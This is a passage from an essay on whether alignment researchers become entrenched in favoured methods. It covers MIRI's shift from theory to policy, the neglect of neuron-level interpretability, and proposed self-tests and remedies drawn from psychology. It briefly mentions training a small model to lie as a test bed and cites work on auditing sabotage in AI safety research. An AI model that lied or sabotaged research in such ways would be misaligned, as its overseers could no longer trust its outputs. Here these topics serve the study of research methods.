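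But the team's original aim was to decompose a model into all of its concepts, and a linear probe doesn't do that. Sparse autoencoders were also too new for anyone to have long experience with them, and it is normal to try improving a tool before deciding that it doesn't work. When the researchers did run the test, they reported a result that went against their own prediction and their previous year's work.

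A general preference for certain kinds of technique, rather than attachment to one method, may have held them back. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits to a strong bias among interpretability researchers, its own team included, towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. This preference could well come from training in mathematics or physics, but the team's admission doesn't settle the matter, because it could also come from journals and colleagues who reward novelty, or from people who already enjoy elegant methods choosing interpretability.

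The neglect of neurons lasted longer and is harder to excuse, although it was reasonable at first. In 2023 the figures for neurons were very poor. Researchers did not yet have AI agents that could run thousands of small experiments on neurons, and some of the models they studied were messier than today's. But Arora and colleagues' fair comparison does not seem to have required anything new, and the standard example from InceptionV1 went unchallenged for years.

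The theory of superposition may have worked like a chess player's schema. Once researchers expected each neuron to mix several features, they may have taken every confusing neuron as more evidence for the theory, and few may have looked for simpler explanations. If so, this is the closest example in this history to the Einstellung effect. But a whole field can also be mistaken because its best evidence is misleading, and some researchers kept studying neurons throughout.

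Cammarata learned the field by looking at neurons and has now concluded that everyone should look at neurons, so this change of mind might be a return to an old habit. The best reply is that people without that history, such as Arora and colleagues, reached similar results by other methods.

### MIRI's move from proofs to persuasion

MIRI's researchers believed that making a very capable AI system safe first required a mathematical understanding of what a trustworthy agent is. Around 2013 the organisation also hoped that a small team might build such a system. Its 2014 technical agenda listed problems such as how an agent should reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

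An early result on cooperation illustrates this work. Two programs play a game in which each can cooperate or betray the other, and each can read the other's code. Both follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other program cooperates". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. When a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, the theorem implies that the system can prove the statement itself.

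Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. This satisfies the theorem's condition, so a proof exists and both programs cooperate.

The result is exact and surprising, but it concerns short programs that can search for proofs without limit. Nobody can prove from a language model's billions of parameters that it will cooperate. Deep learning produces capable systems that no one designed from such principles, so it was the main evidence against expecting this kind of theory to be usable in time.

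MIRI responded to the rise of machine learning earlier than its critics tend to remember. In 2016 it added a second research agenda, about machine-learning systems, which stalled when several of the people behind it left. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of the work private. At the end of 2020 it said in a strategy update that this programme had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication before research, since it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

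MIRI's best-known thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, turned to the general public with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky already had experience with popular writing, having drawn many people into the field with essays and a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Most of the mathematicians on the agent foundations team instead left MIRI in 2024 to continue their work independently. An organisation can thus change course by changing its staff, in which case its history shows little about whether a trained theorist can learn to work differently.

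MIRI's leaders decided that neither theory nor experiments would be ready soon enough to solve alignment. Many of their critics had wanted them to decide instead that experiments were the better route. Critics can call the belief that survived all these changes entrenched, but MIRI can answer that nothing has yet refuted it.

### Did people drop theory too soon?

Some people think that MIRI's pessimism itself did damage. Only a handful of people had ever tried to develop the theory when the best-known theorists in the field announced that it would come too late, which gave newcomers and funders an obvious reason to go elsewhere. Many of them may also have mistaken this judgement about timing for a judgement that the theory was worthless.

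MIRI's pessimistic forecast plausibly kept agent foundations small, but this is hard to show. The field is tiny today, but it had few theorists even when MIRI was hopeful. If Wentworth is right that newcomers drift towards problems with quick results, it would have stayed small anyway. The claim needs evidence from people who left theory, or never entered it, and gave MIRI's forecast as their reason at the time.

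MIRI's judgement depended on how fast theorists work, and that may have changed. Soares's estimate of about a century assumed that they would continue at their old pace. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A theorist who couldn't prove a conjecture in 2022 may now be able to give it to an AI system.

How much AI speeds up theoretical work depends on how theorists spend their time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they spend 60% of it proving things and 40% working out what to prove, and that AI makes the proving 100 times faster. The work would then take 0.4 + 0.6/100 = 0.406 of the original time, so a century of work would take about 41 years. If working out what to prove took only 5% of the time, it would take about six years.

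Agendas whose problems are already precisely stated should therefore gain most from AI, since its best-known successes in mathematics are answers to questions that people had already posed. The complexity-theory work that UK AISI supports often fits this description. Agent foundations fits it less well, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. But AI could still help them test definitions. If a proposed definition of trust has absurd consequences, AI might prove this in an afternoon, and the theorist could move on to the next definition.

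Faster progress in AI also leaves less time for theory. If systems beyond human control are three years away, 41 years is as hopeless as a century, and even six is too long unless many more people join in. AI mathematics has therefore weakened one reason for giving up theory, its slowness, and may have strengthened another, the shortage of time. A researcher who still dismisses every theoretical agenda as too slow, without redoing the estimate, resembles the chess players who kept rejecting a plan after another piece's move had made it good again. Someone who dismisses theory because it describes the wrong systems has no such reason to reconsider, because proving theorems faster doesn't make them apply to the right systems.

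The study of neurons is a clearer example than theory of an approach that researchers neglected for too long, because several groups have returned to it and reported their results. Nobody has yet published a comparable check of theory.

### The groups that left no record

Anyone who picks case histories already knows how they ended. The researchers who stayed with neurons between 2020 and 2025 look far-sighted now, but if the 2026 results had gone against them, they would have made a good example of entrenchment, even though their reasons would have been the same.

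Groups that never changed course are also much harder to find, since few teams publish a post saying that they will continue as before. Suppose 20 groups encounter evidence against their approach. Five change and explain why, five change quietly and ten continue. Someone who reads only the explanations will see five groups that all responded to the evidence, even though ten of the 20 didn't change. Some of those ten may have been right to continue and others may be deeply entrenched, but readers can't tell which from the published record.

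Research groups that write about changing course are describing their own decisions in hindsight. Nanda described how little the old approach had taught the team while recommending the new one to other researchers, so he had some reason to sharpen the contrast. MIRI kept much of its work after 2017 private, so outsiders can't tell what its researchers tried or how early they began to doubt it.

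## How a research group could test itself

A group that wonders whether training is narrowing its members' choices could collect evidence during its work, which would be better than relying on these accounts in hindsight. This section proposes four tests. Psychologists have tried the design behind one of them on chess players, and social scientists have collected forecasts of research results for years, but nobody appears to have used any of the four to look for entrenchment in an alignment group.

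### Paired research problems

Chess players who missed a better move in one position found it in a nearly identical position that ruled out the familiar move. A research group could compare its members in the same way:

1. Organisers from outside the group choose a problem that the group's usual method solves passably and another method solves better.
2. They make a second version in which the usual method doesn't work.
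3. They draw lots to decide who gets which version, ask everyone for the best method they can find, and have everyone work for the same length of time.
4. They note which methods each person considers, tries and finally recommends.
5. Anyone who misses the better method while the usual one works then gets the second version, to check that they can find it at all.

The time is fixed because people with a passable answer tend to stop early. It should also be generous, because a tight limit would make slow people look incapable. In the main experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, candidate masters needed two minutes on average to find the shorter mate even after the familiar one had been removed, while international masters needed 23 seconds.

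The organisers have to know the right answer in advance. For Mira's group, they could train a small model to lie about certain topics, so that they know when it is lying. Everyone gets the model and a few hundred labelled answers. Half the group also gets a trained sparse autoencoder whose features catch 70% of the lies, while the other half gets no autoencoder and too little computing time to train one. A linear probe would catch 90% for either half, and the organisers count how many people in each half think of using one.

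The organisers could also draw test problems from settled research questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from 724 public leaderboards, each with a stated goal and a known winner. The organisers would still have to invent the version of each problem in which the usual method fails, and exclude anyone who had read the original paper.

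Suppose 40 people take part, 20 with each version. Seven of the 20 who can use the usual method (35%) find the better one, compared with 15 of the 20 who can't (75%). The gap is 40 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/20 + 0.75 × 0.25/20) ≈ 0.28, or 28 points, so the true gap probably lies between 12 and 68 points. The usual method almost certainly got in the way, but the group would have only a vague idea of how much.

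Even a precise gap wouldn't show that training was responsible, because anyone might stop at a ready-made tool. The organisers would therefore need a second set of people who are about as skilled but trained in something else. These results are invented:

| Training | Found the better method, usual method available | Found the better method, usual method disabled |
|---|---|---|
| In the usual method | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
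| In something else | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Here the tool hardly distracts people who weren't trained to use it, so entrenchment is the likely explanation. If the people trained in the usual method had scored 7 and 7, the explanation would be that they lack the skill to find the better method. If both groups had scored 7 and 15, the explanation would be that most people stop at a passable answer, whatever their training.

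This comparison needs far more people. The gap is 40 points in one row and 5 in the other, and the 35-point difference has a margin of error of about 40, so it could be due to chance. With 40 people in each cell, the margin falls to about 28, but that requires 160 people, over a quarter of the 600 or so full-time equivalents in the 2025 headcount of technical AI safety. The organisers also can't randomly assign people's training, so those who chose sparse coding may already have been less inclined to look for simple methods before they trained in it.

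### Separating judgement from coding skill

A mathematician might think of the right experiment but fail to program it, and in the paired test this would look like a failure to find the better method. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well people and AI models choose experiments, solved this problem by giving every participant the same AI agent to write and run the code. Participants only describe experiments and interpret the results.

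The study has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as that task's baseline.

The researchers scored efficiency with a compute multiplier. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 GPU-hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts' results varied widely. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a result changes when the same experiment runs twice, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

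An alignment group could borrow this arrangement and choose some tasks that suit its usual method and some that don't. If Mira is more efficient than outsiders on the tasks that suit sparse coding, she has a comparative advantage on them. If she also keeps spending GPU-hours on sparse coding in the other tasks, long after her own scores show it falling behind, she looks entrenched. The group could check the logs to see when she first tried another method.

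A paired test with 40 people would cost about $365,000, based on the average human attempt, which cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Participants also need a practice task, because otherwise the group might mistake inexperience with the system for rigid thinking. A monitoring program rejected between five and six of the experts' proposed experiments per attempt, three quarters of them for being too vague, and the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten.

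TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which is what Wentworth and his critics mostly argue about. Its participants receive a problem, along with a fast, reliable score of a kind that alignment researchers seldom have. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks that could be chance.

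### Commitments made in advance

Paired problems can't show why Mira spent another year on sparse coding after a probe had beaten it. To study that, a group could have its members commit themselves before an experiment:

1. Each researcher writes down how likely they think it is that their approach will do what they want from it.
2. They say how likely a bad result would be if the approach is sound, and how likely if it isn't.
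3. They name the result that would make them move, and how much of their time they would move.
4. A colleague outside the project keeps the answers.
5. After the experiment, the researcher gives a new probability. Six months later, the colleague checks what they are working on.

The answers to the first two steps determine how far the researcher should change their mind. Suppose Mira is 70% confident that her features can catch kinds of lie nobody has labelled. Her colleagues plan to test them on a hidden kind. She says the features would fail this test 20% of the time if she is right about them and 80% of the time if she is wrong. They fail. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should now be

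(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

Her own figures therefore imply a drop of 33 points. If she drops to 50%, she has made about 60% of that change.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts this way. He called those who draw on many ideas foxes and those who rely on one big idea hedgehogs. When a result surprised them, foxes updated their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. On some exercises, the hedgehogs updated in the wrong direction. A hedgehog in Mira's place would still be about 64% confident. These percentages come from political forecasters, so they are at best a rough guide to alignment researchers.

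One field experiment comes closer to research. Doctoral students, academics and policy practitioners forecast the results of a randomised trial, and some of them first learned that a pilot had found no effect. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023), this news changed the forecasts little, and people who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to it. Experts can have good reasons to discount a pilot, but in this case the forecasts were too optimistic.

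AI systems have already made commitments of this kind. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed small experiments, set the threshold each result had to pass and forecast whether it would, all before a separate agent tried to run them. In TasteVal, a version of an AI model that had to keep thinking between experiments often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the difference could be chance, and it also read more widely and thought for longer. Human teams have done less. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked 12 coauthors for their expectations before the experiments began, but did not require them to say what would change their minds. Two put the chance that an agent's paper would reach a set standard at 10% or less, and one put it at 95%.

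A researcher who doesn't want to change approach can set a threshold that no plausible result will cross. Colleagues should therefore estimate beforehand how likely a result is to cross it, and not count a commitment that has only a 1% chance of applying. Excuses are harder to prevent. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists three that experts used after failed forecasts: they were only off on timing, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. Alignment researchers might similarly say "the model was too small", "we nearly matched the probe" or "the training run was unstable".

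Sometimes the training run really was unstable, and the researcher is right to break the commitment. To allow for this, the group could agree in advance what would count as a flawed experiment, and ask someone who hasn't seen the result to check for it. It also helps to record Mira's new probability separately from what she works on next. If she now gives her features a 37% chance but continues because her grant requires it, her thinking is still flexible.

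### Forecasts from inside and outside

A group could also test whether its members expect too much of their own methods. Before a series of experiments, people inside and outside the agenda would each estimate the probabilities of the same outcomes, such as "the sparse features will catch more lies than the probe". About half the outcomes should concern the group's own method, and the rest other people's methods.

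The Brier score is a simple way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Mira says 80% and the features lose, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An outsider who says 30% scores 0.09. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that someone who always says 50% will score 0.25.

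The score is strictly proper, which means that people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose Mira thinks the chance is 70%. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound confident, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Entrenched researchers should forecast less accurately than outsiders on questions about their own method and about as well on the rest. The direction of the errors matters too. If the group gave its method an average 70% chance of winning and the method won 40% of the time, its members were too optimistic. But optimists may be more likely to join an agenda. The group could check this by asking recruits the same questions in their first week, and by seeing whether veterans lower their forecasts after a series of defeats.

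Questions vary in difficulty, so scores are comparable only when everyone answers the same ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that someone who always gives the correct average frequency of an event scores 0.25 if it happens half the time but 0.0475 if it happens 5% of the time (lower is better). A group that forecasts mostly rare events will therefore look very skilled. The wording and layout should also be the same for everyone, because *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) found that people give higher forecasts when an on-screen slider covers a wider range.

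### How well researchers predict results

Forecasts can serve this purpose only if someone can predict experiments, and in AI research the record is poor. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 experts in language technology saw pairs of ideas from published papers and judged which idea had worked better. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five experts judged each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. When only the best scorer on each topic was counted, accuracy was 60%. A language model fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs got 64.4%.

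The pairs were harder than average, since the same model was right 77% of the time on the full set. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could easily be 60% or 35%. The experts also didn't share a wrong theory to any great extent. Each agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

Wen and colleagues did find one shared weakness. When the more mathematically complex of two ideas failed, people had often expected it to win. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has admitted to a similar bias. A group worried about this could include in its test some pairs in which a plain method beat an elegant one.

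Safety researchers may also be poor at forecasting their own experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that before each of six AI safety experiments, three or four researchers, including the one running it, predicted the main results and did so poorly.

Social scientists have much more data, and it is more encouraging. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was quite informative. Experts are also reasonably good at predicting which published findings will replicate, according to PAA's notice about a programme that assessed social and behavioural research, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) were more guarded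 in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, and concluded that running a replication is far more informative than forecasting its outcome.

Whether knowing a field makes people better at forecasting its results is less clear. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that it didn't. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2024) covers a project in which social scientists did no better on average than simple statistical models or the general public, but those with expertise in the subject were more accurate than the others. They were forecasting trends in society rather than the results of experiments, which may explain why this finding differs from DellaVigna and Vivalt's. In *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) set out to settle the question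 for biomedicine with a large randomised trial, due to run until March 2026. If expertise gives little advantage in general, an alignment group would have to do worse than outsiders, not just tie with them, to show signs of entrenchment.

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate, so confidence is a poor guide to who forecasts well. But people may know which questions they can answer. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts correctly predicted the results of natural science experiments only about 20% of the time. Their accuracy was about 80% on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they thought only an experiment could answer. A group should therefore collect a probability for each question rather than ask members how well they forecast.

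Some forecasting error is unavoidable because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how far off even a perfect forecaster would be. They also compared the AI models' predictions with a naive forecast that each score would equal the previous one. Without both figures, an alignment group may blame its members' training for errors that come from noise.

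### Pivot size after a negative result

The remaining test uses publications, so nobody has to sit an exam. It compares researchers' pivot sizes, which measure how far new papers depart from earlier ones, before and after a negative result about their method:

1. Choose a negative result and fix its date before looking at anyone's later work. Google DeepMind's 2025 findings on sparse autoencoders would be a candidate.
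2. List everyone who had published with the method in the previous three years.
3. Match each of them with a researcher of similar seniority, output and past pivot size whose own method had no such setback.
4. Compare how much the average pivot size changes in each group over the next two years.

Suppose the average rises from 0.20 to 0.35 among the affected researchers and from 0.20 to 0.25 in the comparison group. The negative result then seems to account for 0.10 of the 0.15 rise among the affected researchers. The comparison group is needed because the field changes quickly, and people would have drifted from their old topics anyway. The estimate is more believable if the two groups had moved at the same pace before the result. Hill and colleagues' study of retractions applied much the same logic to thousands of scientists, but no one appears to have tried it on a setback in alignment.

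The standard pivot score counts cited journals, so it would miss a switch from sparse autoencoders to probes. An alignment group could apply the same formula to methods instead. If 90% of a researcher's experiments used sparse autoencoders and 10% used probes, and those shares later became 20% and 80%, the pivot size would be about 0.65. The people who sort experiments by method shouldn't know whether a paper came before or after the negative result.

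To look for entrenchment, analysts would compare veterans of the method with newcomers to it. If newcomers pivoted by 0.16 and veterans by 0.04, long practice may be holding the veterans back. But veterans may also have more to lose by switching, or may have found a real flaw in the negative result. Pivot size can't distinguish between these explanations, and a large pivot can be a mistake. Papers also appear months after the work. People who leave research stop publishing, so the analysts would have to find out where the missing authors went.

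### Small groups and bad incentives

Most alignment teams are much too small for these numbers. With ten people, the paired test might give two successes out of five against four out of five. The gap is again 40 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −15 to 95, so the result is nearly worthless. Forecasting has the same problem when there are few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls Brier scores based on fewer than 20 questions "extremely noisy".

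Ten people could each do four problems, two in each version. This gives 20 attempts per version and compares each person's results across the two versions. The better method would need to differ from problem to problem, because someone who has just discovered probes will think of them again. Using many different problems also helps. In TasteVal, a model's efficiency often differed enormously between tasks, and most of the uncertainty came from which tasks the study included. Groups would have to pool their records for the pivot comparison.

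People may also behave differently because they know about the test. Someone who expects a hidden better method will search harder than usual, so a paired test probably understates the problem. The problem can still show up, since most of the chess players missed the shortest win even though they knew they should look for it. Forecasts are easier to game, because the forecaster may also run the experiment and can stop when the result matches. Using a separate Coder, as TasteVal did, would prevent some of this. TasteVal also hid the final scores from participants, and its researchers discarded submissions that an AI auditor had flagged for breaking the rules, after confirming the violations. Above all, if a group ties pay or promotion to these tests, it will mostly learn how well its members can pass them.

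Researchers who are stuck in their ways probably wouldn't notice, just as the chess players didn't, so asking them isn't a reliable test, though it would be much easier. If Mira were asked which methods she had rejected, she couldn't list the ones that never occurred to her. Self-reports are still useful for things people do know about themselves, such as when a grant ends or when they first read a paper.

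The hardest problem is that nobody knows the right answer to many questions in alignment, so researchers sometimes use expert agreement instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. To measure agreement, they compared each pair's preferences with those of a different pair that judged the same proposals. Before discussion, agreement was about 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77% on a final set of 92 comparisons in which the scores were far apart. Some of the early disagreement came from people misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix.

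Agreement is a bad standard for detecting entrenchment, though it is reasonable for testing whether an AI model judges proposals as people do, which is what Baig and colleagues wanted. In 2023, most interpretability researchers might have agreed that sparse autoencoders were a better bet than individual neurons, and a test based on their agreement would have given a lower score to anyone who preferred neurons. For now, a group can test itself properly only on questions whose answers it can check, such as whether a model with a planted lie is lying. It would then have to assume that its members choose methods the same way when they work on systems nobody has built yet.

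## What reduces entrenchment and what it costs

No published trial appears to have tested a remedy for entrenchment on alignment researchers. Most existing trials tested students on puzzles, and several popular remedies are supported only by theory. Every remedy will also push some researchers to abandon approaches they were right to keep.

### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to warn people that a familiar method may keep them from seeing a better one, but the results are mixed. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) reports that Luchins cut the Einstellung effect by about 55% by telling some of his participants "don't be blind". It also lists three studies of creative tasks in which warnings made no difference, including one in which researchers told people outright that the examples they had just seen tend to restrict creativity.

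Neroni and Crilly suspected that people ignore such warnings because they think the danger applies to others. They randomly assigned students recruited online to three groups. The first group solved water jar problems and then learned whether they had missed a shortcut. The second read about the jar experiments and answered questions on them, and the third did arithmetic. Everyone then solved letter mazes. The same long path worked in six mazes before they reached one that also had a shorter path.

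Of those who had just seen their own performance on the jars, 72% took the long path, compared with 94% of those who had only read about the effect and 92% of those who did arithmetic. The general warning didn't help, while the personal demonstration helped about one person in five. The result is fragile because the researchers excluded 59 of the 168 participants for not completing the activities properly. The mazes also came straight after the jars, so the benefit may not last. But the result suggests that a group that tests its members with paired research problems should show them what they missed.

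Warnings seem to help least when people know a lot about the subject. *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that telling baseball fans not to use their knowledge of the game did not help them with word puzzles designed to mislead them.

The eye-tracking studies in chess suggest a reason. People whose attention is drawn to the familiar solution may respond to a warning by searching longer in the same places. Suppose a player spends 90% of a ten-second search on the familiar squares. Doubling the search to 20 seconds, divided the same way, gives the rest of the board only one extra second. Telling the player where to look would help more, but somebody would first have to suspect where the better move is.

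### Taking the familiar method away

In the chess experiments, every expert who missed the better move found it once the familiar one no longer worked. Ninomiya and colleagues point out that people have to give up their usual procedure when it fails.

This works only for people who can find the alternative. In the last of Neroni and Crilly's mazes, the long path led nowhere, and 77 of the 109 participants still failed to find the short one. Having seen their own mistake on the jar problems made no significant difference to whether they found it.

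A research group could ban its usual method for the first two weeks of each project. Under that rule, Mira would have had to try something other than sparse coding. The group would lose up to two weeks of work whenever the usual method was the right one. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on researchers.

Psychologists have also tried to remove misleading ideas rather than methods. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, report that telling people to forget such ideas can protect them from getting stuck. But a method someone has used for four years is harder to forget than a word from a minute ago.

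### Breaks

Putting a problem aside for a while helps on average, according to the meta-analysis *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). It helps more with tasks that have many possible answers than with word puzzles. One explanation is that people forget misleading ideas during the break. The review *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people who had seen misleading cues were more likely to solve the problem once they had forgotten the cues, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely.

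A short break won't erase knowledge built up over years. Wiley had 40 people attempt the same word puzzles twice, either straight away or after about ten minutes of other tasks. Of the misleading puzzles they had missed the first time, people who knew little about baseball solved about 24% after a break and 9% without one. People who knew more about baseball solved 10% after a break and 21% without one. Wiley concluded that experts should keep working, because the wrong answer comes back to mind each time they return to the problem.

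That conclusion needs more evidence, because each group had only about ten people. Those who knew more about baseball also gained from carrying on with the neutral puzzles (about 53% compared with 25%), which their knowledge of baseball can't explain. In later work that Wiley and Jolly mention, only a hint about the solution during the break helped people who knew more about baseball. Experts may therefore need new information more than time.

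### Arguing the opposite case

These remedies help people think of an alternative. Mira already knew about the probe, so she may have needed help judging the evidence instead.

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. Telling the students to be objective and unbiased did not change their tendency to find such research more convincing when it supported their own view. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite did reduce this bias.

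Mira could similarly ask whether she would have spent a year improving the probe if her features had caught 90% of the lies and the probe 70%. If not, she needs a reason for treating the two methods differently. Her worry about lies that nobody has labelled may be one.

The exercise takes minutes, but the participants were students with opinions about a policy, and an experienced researcher may be better at inventing reasons. A group could ask someone else, or an AI system, to argue the opposite case. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI affects innovation, suggests having an AI system write the strongest case for an idea before a panel scores it.

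### Humility and outside interests

Trinh recommends humility and focusing on learning rather than on proving one's competence. The evidence comes from a survey of 57 healthcare staff, not a trial, and Trinh tested 18 combinations of measures. Even with a looser standard of evidence than usual, humility mattered in only five of the 12 combinations that included it, and a focus on learning in only one of six.

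The colleagues' ratings of the participants may also reflect little more than whom they liked. Their ratings of humility and adaptability had a correlation of 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. On another measure of flexibility, which asked participants to rank possible responses to eight situations, people who considered themselves humble were, if anything, slightly less flexible.

Dane's two suggestions, a changing task environment and attention to matters outside one's field, still rest on theory. An outside interest has few drawbacks, but moving people to a new task every year could set them back a lot, because they would keep losing the benefit of what they had just learned.

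### Partners and outsiders

Other people can supply the new information that experts seem to need. Wiley and Jolly had 21 pairs of students solve ten misleading baseball puzzles together. Pairs of fans and pairs of people who knew little about baseball each solved about six, while mixed pairs solved eight. In the mixed pairs, each partner supplied about half of the correct answers. Wiley and Jolly suggest that saying the wrong baseball answer aloud helps people move past it.

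With only seven pairs of each kind, the difference between the mixed pairs and the pairs of fans could be due to chance. Wiley and Jolly also compared the pairs with people who had worked alone in earlier studies, where a fan solved about two misleading puzzles and a novice about four. A fan and a novice who worked separately and pooled their answers would solve about five (1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%), while the mixed pairs solved eight. But pairs of every kind also beat the same calculation on the ten neutral puzzles, solving about 9.5 when it predicts 7.5. These students may simply have been better at word puzzles than the people in the earlier studies, or had an easier version of the task.

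The best-known evidence on outsiders comes from contests. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and had opened to more than 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's field.

This can be consistent with the pivot penalty, because a contest differs from a career in two ways. The scientists chose problems they thought they could solve, and the companies needed only one good answer, which a large group of outsiders can provide even if most of them fail. If 100 outsiders each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

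De Freitas and colleagues review design contests and find that letting entrants see the leading entries raises average quality but makes the entries less original. An alignment group that runs a contest to escape its own habits should therefore keep the entries secret until the end. It should also describe the problem without describing its usual solution.

Contests suit problems with a checkable answer, such as finding a lie planted in a model. They can't show that the group running the contest chose the wrong problem, because that group writes the question. They also take time to judge, since someone has to read the bad entries.

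### Bringing other disciplines into alignment

Some programmes try to bring outsiders in for longer. PIBBSS runs fellowships for researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Refine looked for people who might start entirely new agendas. According to Refine's organisers, both programmes struggled to recruit from as wide a range of backgrounds as they wanted. Careers advice may be part of the reason. If it lists only existing agendas, a biologist who can't contribute to any of them may conclude that the field doesn't need biologists.

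Nobody appears to have compared graduates of these programmes with similar people who joined an ordinary one. Counting how many graduates still work in alignment would be misleading, because a biologist who spends a summer with an interpretability mentor may become one more interpretability researcher. A better measure would be how many new methods or questions a programme adds, and how many are still in use several years later. These programmes take up mentors' time and probably produce some weak early papers, since newcomers may not know what others have already tried.

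### Rivals who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, a term that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and say in advance what each side expects. This approach might have helped with the dispute about sparse autoencoders. Marks objected to the Google DeepMind experiment only after the results came out. If he had helped design it, he could have raised his objection beforehand and proposed a fairer test.

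The method works less well when no experiment can settle the question soon. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute described a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussions. This doesn't show either group was entrenched, because they had little new evidence to respond to.

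An adversarial collaboration can take months, and a weak result may not change either side's mind. Such a collaboration is most worthwhile when many people's work depends on the answer.

### Separate communities

Wentworth's proposal to keep some researchers apart from the existing field has some support from simulations. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that was slightly better. Each scientist used whichever method had looked better so far and shared the results with some of the others.

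When everyone saw all the results, an unlucky run of early results could lead the whole community to drop the better method, and nobody then collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Communities with fewer connections settled on the better method more often, but took longer. In later simulations, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that having fewer connections improves accuracy only when the problem is hard, for instance because the methods differ little and each experiment is small.

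Alignment may well be such a problem, but these are simulations, and real researchers don't choose methods by a simple rule. Separate communities will also repeat each other's mistakes. They need to compare results at some point, or the better method may never spread.

### Funding a portfolio

A funder worried about entrenchment can leave existing researchers where they are and hire other people for other approaches. Suppose a laboratory has 20 people working on sparse coding and wants ten on something else. If it moves ten of the 20, it has to retrain them and loses half of its current work. If it hires ten newcomers who know the other method, it keeps the current work but pays ten more salaries.

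The pivot penalty makes hiring more attractive. Hiring also means the funder doesn't have to find out whether the original 20 are entrenched, which is extremely hard. No trial has compared the two policies, though, and a portfolio won't really be varied if everyone choosing the projects learned the same methods.

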